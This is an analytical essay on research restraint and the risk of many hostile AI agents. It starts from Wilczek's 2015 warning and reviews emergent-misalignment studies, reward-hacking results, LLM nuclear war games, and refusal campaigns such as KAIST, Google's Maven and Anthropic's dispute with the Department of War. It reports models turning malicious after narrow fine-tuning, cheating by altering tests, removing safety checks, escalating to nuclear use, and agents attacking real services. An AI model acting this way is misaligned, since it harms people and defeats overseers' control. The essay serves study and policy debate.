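# Research restraint and the risk of creating large numbers of powerful, hostile AI agents

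## Wilczek's warning and what restraint can mean

Research restraint means that a researcher or institution chooses not to do something it could do, such as run an experiment, publish a result or release a product, or does it only under safeguards. Physicists, biologists and computer-security specialists have practised it. One argument for restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) is that research could produce large numbers of capable machines that attack people or their property. Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, briefly described that danger in 2015.

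Wilczek (2015) warned that without "careful restraint and tact" researchers could wake up to find they had enabled "armies of powerful, clever, vicious paranoiacs". He was thinking mainly of military AI. The warning appears in *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*, his answer when the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think.

### The argument of the 2015 essay

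Wilczek begins his short essay with what the biologist Francis Crick called the Astonishing Hypothesis, that mind is an emergent property of matter. Neuroscientists have found no boundary that would count against it, and computers reproduce more and more of the behaviour that people call intelligent. If the hypothesis is true, Wilczek reasons, then all intelligence is machine intelligence, and natural and artificial intelligence differ only in how they are made. He grants that this difference is large, since a brain runs many noisy units at once, while most computers work through their steps one after another on much faster digital parts. But if a mind does not need a brain, there is no obvious reason why bad character would need one. Wilczek drew that conclusion himself in a chapter for the 2019 book *Possible Minds*, which Morris quotes in *Frank Wilczek's simple answer to three contentious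 questions about AI*. Asked whether an artificial intelligence can be evil, Wilczek replied that it would be very surprising if it could not.

Wilczek's second observation is that AI, unlike an alien invasion, comes from people in a particular culture and reflects that culture's values.

The third comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason is the slave of the passions, by which he meant roughly all motives other than reasoning itself. In Wilczek's modern terms, incentives drive behaviour, not abstract logic. Greater intelligence makes a machine better at achieving whatever aim its makers gave it, but does not correct that aim. Predicting what a powerful AI will do therefore requires asking who built it and what they wanted from it.

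This is why autonomous soldiers and drones alarm Wilczek more than other kinds of AI. An armed force would want such machines to be alert to threats and skilled at fighting them. He calls these positive values but warns that, "gone even slightly awry", they turn into paranoia and aggression, even if nobody intends it.

He does not say how the slide would happen, but elementary decision theory supplies one way. Suppose a sentry machine estimates a probability *p* that an approaching object is an attacker. Firing on a harmless object does harm *F*, and letting an attacker through does harm *M*. The machine minimizes the average harm by firing whenever *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the designers count a missed attack as nine times worse than a false alarm, the machine fires on anything it rates as more than 10% likely to be an attacker.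 If they raise that to ninety-nine times to be safe, the threshold drops to 1%, and 99% of the objects that only just cross it are harmless. The machine's reasoning is as good as it was before. When two such machines face each other, each has good reason to expect an attack, because the other is so ready to fire.

Wilczek allows that incentives could go wrong in many other ways, but he thinks the military route is the most plausible because armed forces are rich, spend a great deal on AI research and feel compelled to keep up with their rivals. He adds in a parenthesis that this compulsion is itself a matter of anticipating threats and preparing to combat them. That remark connects the essay's second observation to its third. If AI takes on the values of the people who build it, an institution whose job is to be vigilant will pass that vigilance on to its AI, and will be reluctant to reduce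 it while it has a rival.

One reply is that aggression is a trait of the human animal and has no necessary link with intelligence. A writer in Quillette (2017) pointed to pandas, which descend from the same predator as other bears and are gentle but no less intelligent, and to dogs, which people bred to serve them. On this view, people will shape AI too, and it will not develop a drive for conquest by accident. This is a fair point against the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine will turn on its makers. It is weaker against Wilczek, who agrees that the makers shape AI and worries about what some of them will ask for, just as people have also bred dogs to guard and to fight. The reply does show that the outcome depends on human choices, so restraint could affect it.

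Wilczek does not say who should show restraint, what they should refrain from, or how anyone would check. He gives the reasons above for thinking the military route is likelier than the others, but he offers no evidence and qualifies the claim with "seems to me".

### His other statements on AI

Wilczek had joined a public warning the year before. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, put together an op-ed with the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Wilczek as co-authors, and the British newspaper *The Independent* ran it on 1 May 2014. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) named autonomous weapons as a near-term concern, a passage that campaigners for a ban took up in Stop Killer Robots' *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*. Hawking and his colleagues worried more about a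 machine that repeatedly improves its own design until nobody can control it. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks. They called for more of this research but did not ask anyone to stop doing other kinds.

The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* reported that most full-time AI researchers thought such fears premature and liked to compare them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Boris Katz of MIT, one of the sceptics it quoted, did worry that people were giving machines the power to act under rules nobody had fully thought through, and that a machine would sometimes do the wrong thing without any wish to kill. His concern is closer to Wilczek's essay than the op-ed is, because both Katz and Wilczek start from what the builders put into the machines.

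Later in 2015 Wilczek turned the argument into a short story for *Time*. *Reality Bytes* (Wilczek, 2015) is a mock history of "the AI wars", in which the machines have no particular quarrel with humanity but fight each other with people caught in between. The first war, between the delivery drones of two retailers, kills 137 people. The retailers have planted the goal of market dominance so deep in the drones that they cannot remove it. The second is a world war. The great powers rely on robot armies because each feels it must think faster than the others, and designers competing to provide vigilance and "pro-active defense" have produced millions of paranoid machines in a handful of hostile camps. A suspicion about weather manipulation starts the fighting. After the peace, the negotiators fold the surviving military AIs into a police system, which later goes mad and starts the third war.

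The story is a spoof that turns out to be the trailer for a video game of the year 2115, and it is not evidence of anything. But it adds two points to the essay. In the story, rivalry between the builders causes most of the damage, more than any one builder's carelessness does. The rivalry also need not be military, since competition between two shops is enough.

Wilczek once suggested specific measures in a talk to a study group at Arizona State University's law school. Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law's *We are They. They are Us* records that he proposed international standards for AI, civilian review of military AI programmes, mandatory weaknesses that would limit what a system could do, and openness, meaning no secret research. He thought openness was the most promising. He argued that most people are good and can keep the few bad ones in check when research is done in the open, and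 he believed that openness had worked reasonably well in computer security.

Openness is an odd form of restraint because it forbids only secrecy, and it conflicts with the practice of keeping dangerous details out of print. It still makes some sense for the danger Wilczek describes. If states arm because they suspect each other, secrecy makes them more suspicious, and a government that can read its rival's research has less to guess at. The case for openness is much weaker where any reader of a paper could build the dangerous thing alone.

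In *Ecology of Intelligence*, Wilczek (2019) said that machines would take "decades, if not centuries" to overtake human intelligence. He reasoned that a unit in a semiconductor chip has perhaps a hundred connections while a neuron has thousands, and that engineers had nothing like the exponential growth of self-reproducing cells that builds a brain. He expected many kinds of intelligence to coexist for a long time, and he welcomed this because he thought nobody could program morality into a machine. Machines would have to learn it as people do, by dealing with the world and with others. Even in this calmer talk, he called military demand worrisome because the utility functions of military AI (the scores a system uses to rank outcomes) "could easily go awry".

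These positions are hard to reconcile. Wilczek had stressed to the law school group that people cannot risk mistakes with AI, but learning by experience consists largely of making them. Both positions can hold only if the early mistakes are small and the dangerous systems come late. In *Frank Wilczek in Conversation*, an interview for the physics laboratory CERN, he told Charitos that he works with ChatGPT every day and that people could abuse such systems, but that he sees the development as very positive overall.

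### How far AI had come by 2026

Seven years after the talk, some of the people building AI gave a much shorter timetable. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported in late 2026 that Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, had said that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would matter greatly. A mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had just said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, with help from the company's model Claude, though nobody had yet verified the proof. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, thought the US Congress had perhaps a year left to act. These are opinions and an unverified claim, and Wang has products to sell, but it has become hard to plan on having "decades, if not centuries."

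Wilczek's warning requires his paranoiacs to be capable, numerous and badly aimed, but not to outthink people. It therefore matters more that AI systems have begun to attack real targets. Willison (2026) pointed to a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May 2026. The military has also become a customer for AI. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts that the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Patel expects AIs to make up 99% of the workforce, including soldiers, within twenty years. That figure is a guess, but people now discuss armies of machines seriously as well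 as in satire.

### Terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of its own actions, such as running code or controlling a machine. A chatbot that answers a single question is not an agent, but the model behind it becomes one when somebody connects it to a computer and tells it to find and fix bugs in a program, because it then decides which files to open and which commands to run.

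A hostile agent is one that acts to harm or break into people's systems without authorisation, whatever its inner state. People can establish what an agent did and whether anyone had allowed it, but nobody knows how to establish whether a machine is "paranoiac", or even whether that question has an answer. An agent that breaks into a company's network at the company's request is doing a security test. If it then breaks into the network of a supplier who never agreed, it is hostile, even if it was only pursuing its task too zealously. The definition covers both Katz's blundering machine and Wilczek's vicious one, since the supplier is harmed in much the same way by either.

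Dual-use research has legitimate aims, but others could use its results to cause serious harm. Training an agent to find flaws in software is an example, since the software's owner could fix the flaws it finds and an attacker could exploit them. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. A correct recipe for a poison creates one, however good the author's reasons for writing it down. The two ideas overlap, but a dual-use project can also be dangerous because something escapes from the laboratory, even if nothing is published, and a fact can be hazardous even if no research project produced it.

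### Six points at which restraint can act

A project passes through several stages between the first proposal and the day when strangers can use what came of it, and somebody can hold back at each of them. In order, the points are these:

1. A researcher or a company can refuse the work, whether or not somebody else then takes it on.
2. Researchers across a field, or their governments, can agree on a moratorium, a halt to a defined kind of research until stated conditions are met.
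3. Someone other than the researchers can review how people might misuse the project, and decide on what terms it may go ahead or appear in print.
4. The researchers can contain the experiment behind physical or technical barriers, so that a dangerous organism or AI system stays inside it.
5. Once they have results, they can withhold some or all of them from publication.
6. The developer of a finished AI model can limit access to it, by releasing it in steps or by letting only vetted people use it.

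## How research could produce many hostile agents

Wilczek's sentence about armies of paranoiacs can be divided into four steps, although he did not divide it this way himself. Researchers train a useful trait, such as alertness to threats, into a machine. The trait then appears in situations where nobody wanted it. An army makes many copies of the machine. The copies meet machines that a rival has built in the same way. Separating the steps is useful because the evidence for them is uneven. Arithmetic is enough to show what vigilance and copying can do, but over-generalisation and rivalry need experiments.

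### Training in a useful trait

The sentry machine in the previous section fires when the probability of an attack exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), which is 10% or 1% in the two settings given there. Someone has to choose values for *F*, the harm of a false alarm, and *M*, the harm of a missed attack, and competition pushes them toward a lower threshold. The army that buys the sentry bears *M* itself, and *M* grows as the rival gets faster, because there is less time to recover from a missed attack. *F* falls mostly on other people, such as the crew of a fishing boat that strays too close. If designers count harm to strangers at a tenth of its real size, the ratio of *M* to *F* rises from 9 to 90, and the threshold drops from 10% to about 1.1% without any increase in their fear of an attack.

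Competition also gives each side a reason to build better sensors, which make the choice of threshold matter less. If the sentry can tell a bomber from an airliner almost perfectly, its estimates are close to 0% or 100%, so thresholds of 1% and 10% lead to nearly the same decisions. The threshold still matters for ambiguous objects, which are common in war because each side disguises its forces and sends out decoys.

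The sentry is an illustration and not evidence that any army has set its weapons this way.

### Training that spreads too far

An over-vigilant sentry still does only the job its makers gave it. For it to become vicious more generally, training on one narrow task would have to change its behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025, in work later published in *Nature*, that this can happen to language models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security hole. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by a team at OpenAI (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), describes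 the experiment.

Wang and colleagues found the same thing outside programming. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and then write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each set of answers and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong answers produced misaligned models, and the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

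The team also got the effect from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and a grader scores them. When the grader rewarded wrong answers, the reasoning model o3-mini became misaligned more broadly. A score carries far less information than a full example answer, so the team suspects that training drew on something the model already contained.

To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can try to interpret. From 2.1 million features, they shortlisted 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, then artificially turned these up and down. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in the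 badly trained copies. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, including their other habits.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked where such characters come from. They searched a million web documents for text that activates the relevant features in four models whose weights anyone can download, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Amplifying a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. This gives some support to Wilczek's remark that AI reflects the culture it comes from, although he was thinking of the culture's values rather than its stories.

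The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much of this research claims more than its evidence supports. When they rescored the same answers with different AI judges and slightly different cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material. Training on unpopular tastes in art and design produced 5.9% misaligned answers, and training on toilet humour produced 4.5%. Some models that seem to have turned malicious may therefore have lost part of their safety training because they were fine-tuned on unusual material.

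That criticism changes the baseline, but the effect remains. Wang and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues, who got 40% misaligned answers from a fairly small model that remained 99% coherent. Odd but harmless data produced a rate well below that, though the comparison is rough because the models and judges differ. The effect also varies with the model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that in two families of open models, insecure code produced the effect only in the versions specialised for programming.

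Another objection is that an AI wrote most of the bad examples, so real training data might not have this effect. Wang and colleagues found almost no such effect from human-written errors once they excluded models that had become incoherent. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues did find it in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), where they trained models on chemistry answers from an online forum. One set contained the most upvoted answer to each question, and the other contained the most downvoted. Both sets produced broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers produced more. The quality of the answers evidently matters, but the results from the upvoted set suggest that unfamiliar data has the same side effect here too.

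The effect looks easy to undo, though perhaps less easy than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, first saw an equally quick recovery in another model, which then resisted attempts to misalign it again. But their good examples were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common fixes can hide the behaviour until some cue in the context brings it back.

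For deployed systems, these experiments show that a developer can damage a model's behaviour in areas nobody is checking, but not that this happens often. The bad examples had to make up somewhere between a quarter and three-quarters of the data before Wang's tests detected misalignment, although the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, which could give a developer an early warning. The tests also mostly consist of questions and answers, and a chatbot that only gives harmful advice, such as to rob a bank, is not yet a hostile agent. None of these studies trained a model to be alert to threats, which is the trait Wilczek had in mind.

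Ordinary training can teach models bad behaviour even when nobody writes wrong answers on purpose. In reward hacking, a model scores well without doing the task, for instance by altering the tests that check its code. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of this by MacDiarmid and colleagues, summarised in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026). Models that learned to cheat in the kind of training environments Anthropic uses for its products went on to misbehave in safety tests and in realistic agentic tasks. Several countermeasures worked, including more varied safety training and "inoculation prompting", where the training instructions openly permit the cheating so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. Eshuijs and colleagues object that outsiders cannot easily repeat the work because the models are closed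 and Anthropic reported few of the training details.

OpenAI's own test of the idea gave a milder result. Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, as did a version that had not learned to cheat. But it was more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to know the answer, and more likely to remove safety checks that blocked its objective. This behavior is far from vicious, but a tendency to remove safety checks would still be serious in an armed machine.

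Larger models can become more or less harmful than smaller ones after further training, depending on the role they are trained for. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 open models of different sizes to please simulated users, half of whom rewarded advice that would harm them later. The larger models exploited these users less when playing a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm, on a scale from −1 to +1), but more when acting as a general assistant giving advice about risky habits (+0.81). Most standard safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful. A buyer therefore cannot infer from a model's size or benchmark scores how it will behave after further training for a new role.

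### Ten thousand copies

Once a model exists, copying it costs very little, and across many copies a small error rate produces a large number of errors. Suppose an armed force runs 10,000 agents and each makes 100 judgements a day about whether something is a threat. If one in 100,000 of those million judgements involves a real threat, there are ten real threats a day. If the agents wrongly raise the alarm in 0.1% of harmless cases, there are about 1,000 false alarms a day. Even if the agents catch every real threat, only about 1% of alarms are correct. A sentry with the nine-to-one setting would not fire on evidence that weak, but the ninety-nine-to-one sentry would be right at its threshold for firing.

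This illustration, like the sentry, is not Wilczek's. It also shows why the problem is easy to miss beforehand. A team that tests ten of these agents for a day sees 1,000 judgements and should expect one false alarm, but it has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none.

The copies also share any blind spots from training, so they make the same mistakes. A trained model is a file of numbers, and every copy has the same numbers. If two copies receive the same input, they compute the same probabilities for what to do next. Their actions can still differ, because most systems pick actions with some randomness and each copy has its own record of what has happened so far.

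Suppose all 10,000 agents observe the same harmless event, such as an unusual radar echo, and each has a 0.1% chance of mistaking it for an attack and firing. If their errors are independent, about ten agents will fire, and the number will usually be between four and sixteen. Commanders can plan for that, and the other 9,990 agents provide evidence that the ten are wrong. If the agents always make the same errors, none will fire in 999 out of 1,000 such events, and all 10,000 will fire in the remaining one. The average number that fire per event is ten in both cases. Real copies would fall somewhere between the two. Having them vote would do little to prevent a shared mistake, because the agents would make the same mistake when voting.

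Shared flaws are also easier to fix, because engineers who find a flaw in one copy can repair every copy with a single update. But this works only if they find the flaw before it causes harm and still control the copies.

### Meeting rivals built the same way

Rivalry can make two cautious machines dangerous to each other. Suppose that in a tense encounter the other side's machine opens fire 2% of the time. A sentry that shoots only when the risk of attack exceeds 10% holds its fire, but one with a 1% threshold shoots first. If both sides lower their thresholds to 1%, each creates the threat the other feared. These numbers are again only illustrative, but researchers have put language models in roughly this position.

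*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight agents, all running on the same model, each governed a fictional nation for 14 turns. Each turn, they chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks and disarmament to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack, and a neutral scenario with no prior attack. They ran each combination ten times and scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

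None of the models de-escalated to a statistically significant degree in any scenario. All of them increased their military strength, even though disarmament was available and improved a nation's political stability. The average escalation score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario. Nuclear attacks were rare, making up 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario, and GPT-4 launched none in any scenario. But a version of GPT-4 without any safety training chose them about 7% of the time, so the training evidently made them much less likely. Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They suggest that the models may have picked up a bias from the literature on international relations, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down.

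Payne (2026), of King's College London, used newer models and a more demanding game in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, with two players in each game acting as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced an intention. They then secretly and simultaneously chose actions, which did not have to match their announcements. To simulate accidents in war, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one and told only that player.

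In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes short of an all-out exchange. The list of 30 actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear action only 25% of the time.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Share of games with tactical nuclear use |
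|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models, because they learned that they could pressure it. In scenarios with a deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time and won most of its games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that a simulated accident escalated to all-out war.

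An army that picked a model by its results in such a game would pick whichever one was more willing to escalate. This mechanism is stronger than the one Wilczek described because the army would get an aggressive model just by selecting for victory, without anyone asking for aggression.

The games between copies of the same model show that similarity alone does not determine the outcome. Claude's game against itself reached the nuclear options on turn 4 and ended by turn 7. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear threats. But each model played only one such game, and the scenarios were different, so the contrast could come from chance or the scenarios.

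The strongest objection to these studies is that the prompts produced much of the behavior. In one scenario, Payne told the rising power that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited that line in its written reasoning as a reason to press the attack. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini then treated unpredictability as a strategic asset in its reasoning. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story around it. Every game also had a winner, even those that ended in all-out nuclear war, though a real war of that kind would have none. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) raises the related suspicion that models in experiments on misbehavior may misbehave because their questioner seems to expect it.

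Rivera and colleagues reply that armed forces will also give their systems goals, histories and instructions, so a model that escalates under urgent prompts is a problem wherever people write such prompts. Payne draws a similar conclusion from GPT-5.2, that passing a safety test without a deadline does not show that a model would pass one with a deadline. This seems right, but it supports a claim about how much framing matters. The 95% figure is still weak evidence of how often a real system would use a nuclear weapon.

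The stakes in the war games were also imaginary. A model loses nothing if a fictional city burns, and may treat the exercise as a story. Rivera's team tried to limit this by telling the agents that their actions would have real-world consequences and by not mentioning a simulation, but nobody knows how well that worked. Human players also know that the cities are imaginary, yet Rivera and colleagues note that they tend to act more cautiously than the models did. Pretence also doesn't explain every attack by AI agents, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were attacking a real company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

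The two studies show that ordinary commercial safety training does not reliably keep a model from escalating once somebody gives it an opponent. Both tested language models that picked from a list of options for a head of state, rather than weapons such as drones that pick targets. Payne says that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions.

### Accident, war and study

Hostile agents can come about by accident, by design for war, or by design for study.

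The experiments on bad advice and reward hacking are about accidental hostility, where developers want a useful product but also get hostile behaviour. They have strong reasons to prevent this, and better tests and cleaner data would help them. But it is hard to notice in time, because the misbehaviour can appear in tasks very different from the one they were training the model to do.

Designing machines for war is the case closest to Wilczek's essay. A machine that attacks enemy soldiers does what its owners bought it for, but it is hostile from the point of view of the soldiers, who have not authorised the attack. Better alignment, in the sense of making the machine do what its makers want, does not help those soldiers, though it would help the fishing crew that the sentry mistakes for an enemy, provided the makers care enough about fishing crews to set *F* properly. The remaining risk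 depends on what researchers are willing to build and for whom.

Some researchers deliberately produce harmful behaviour to understand it. They call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed to have a particular disease. Every emergent misalignment experiment above is a small-scale example, and the researchers at Toronto built something closer to a weapon, a self-spreading worm. The justification is the same as in biology, where it is hard to test a cure without a diseased animal. Wang and colleagues could not have found the toxic persona feature without first making toxic models.

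These misaligned models are easy to make, however. Turner and colleagues made theirs by adding a single very small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaving the rest unchanged, and they saw the effect in models small enough to run on a laptop. The method works just as well for someone who wants a misaligned model in order to do harm. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could slip innocent-looking bad advice into a company's training data to turn its model against its users, and their appendix contains the prompts they used to generate that kind of advice.

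## Refusing to work on autonomous weapons

A researcher or company can exercise restraint before a project begins by declining to work on it. People who can build AI systems are scarce, so when some of them refuse military work, armed forces have to pay more, wait longer or use less skilled engineers. Refusal can also make a project less respectable, which keeps students and business partners away. It also shows colleagues elsewhere that they would not be alone if they refused too.

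Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 engineers in a country could work on an autonomous weapon and the project needs 50. If 900 refuse, the project can still fill its posts, but it has to recruit half of the 100 who are willing. It runs short only if more than 950 refuse. Even if a large majority refuse, they may therefore only slow the project down, unless their refusal changes the minds of the remaining engineers, their employer or the government.

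### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot makes every decision about what to shoot. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI, since a sensor and a fixed description of the target can be enough.

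Campaigners usually want to ban weapons that lack "meaningful human control", but governments disagree about what that means. A strict reading requires a person to judge each attack, while a looser one only requires a commander to choose the area, time and type of target beforehand. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) doubts that commanders can meet those duties with weapons whose effects they cannot predict or limit.

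Even a human who approves every strike may exercise little control. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme, which finds possible targets in images and other data. One officer told Manson that he accepted the software's suggestions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." On its busiest day, an American army corps using Maven passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine. If one officer had checked them all in a twelve-hour shift, each would have received less than three minutes. Kraus does not say how many people shared the checking, but a rule that requires only human approval would permit very hurried checks.

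### The open letter of 2015

On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, researchers called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The signatories feared an arms race that would make autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because the weapons need no costly or rare materials and any significant military power could mass-produce them. They expected the weapons to then reach terrorists and dictators through the black market.

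Wilczek signed the open letter. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, an early copy, lists him among 12,904 "other endorsers", separately from 2,274 AI and robotics researchers. Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives a later count of 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 researchers in the field. By signing, Wilczek asked for something more definite than the "careful restraint and tact" in his essay.

The signatories compared themselves to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons. They also worried that colleagues who did build AI weapons would damage the field's reputation and turn the public against it. But they did not promise in the letter to refuse any particular work. By their own argument, refusal would probably not be enough, because if the weapons are cheap and easy to copy, a few willing engineers can supply many armies, which is a good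 reason to ask for a ban as well.

### The boycott of KAIST

On 20 February 2018, the South Korean university KAIST opened a research centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, a large arms company. Jun (2018) reported in *The Korea Times* that the two were joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms. On 4 April, more than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Hinton, Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, announced a boycott of KAIST. They said they would not visit the university, host its staff or contribute to its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

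KAIST replied within hours that it had no intention of developing such weapons (Taipei Times, 2018). Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, then promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The 56 signatories called off the boycott on 9 April (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*).

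The researchers got what they asked for in five days, probably because a leading university depends on foreign colleagues for its standing, but their request was narrow. Park (2018) reported in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* that KAIST said the day after the boycott began that it would keep working with Hanwha and continue its defence research. The centre's four main tasks were an AI command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and object-tracking software. Toby Walsh, the Australian computer scientist who organised the boycott, had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, one of them a submarine. Both descriptions could fit the same submarine, depending on whether someone later arms it and who decides when it fires. The published terms for ending the boycott did not include inspections.

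### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017, and Google joined later that year to help label people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. People still decided what to strike, so this was not an autonomous weapon. Google kept its role quiet until journalists revealed it in March 2018. Managers told staff the contract was worth "only" $9 million, but leaked messages showed executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2019).

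More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to stop, as Digital Trends reported, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. According to Android Authority, she said the backlash had been bad for the company. A dozen resignations could not have left Google short of engineers, but managers could see from the thousands of signatures whom they might lose next and how the company looked to people it wanted to hire.

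Greene's announcement covered only one contract, and The Intercept (2018) noted that Google did not promise to stay out of other military AI work. Six days later, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications the company would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics, the main clause ruled out weapons and anything else made or used chiefly to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury. The list also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. People could still argue over whether software that labels drone footage "directly" facilitates injury.

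On 4 February 2025 Google dropped both promises. Demis Hassabis, the head of its research company Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika defended the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*, citing global competition for leadership in AI and writing that "democracies should lead in AI development". Hassabis had signed the 2015 letter against a military AI arms race. His new position does not strictly contradict the letter, since a company can work for armed forces without building autonomous weapons, but Google no longer has a public rule against building them. Employees had won the pledge less than seven years earlier by pressing their managers, and the company could withdraw it without asking anyone outside.

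### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (also called the Department of Defense) was over two uses of its model, Claude, not over military work in general. The company held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first developer of leading AI models to put them on the government's classified networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

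In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and demanded that he accept such a term by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The department wanted to decide for itself, within the law, how to use Claude, while Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses even if they were lawful.

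On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Claude's use in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products removed within 180 days. Contractors also had to stop using them in work for the department, so Anthropic's refusal lost it much more than its own contract.

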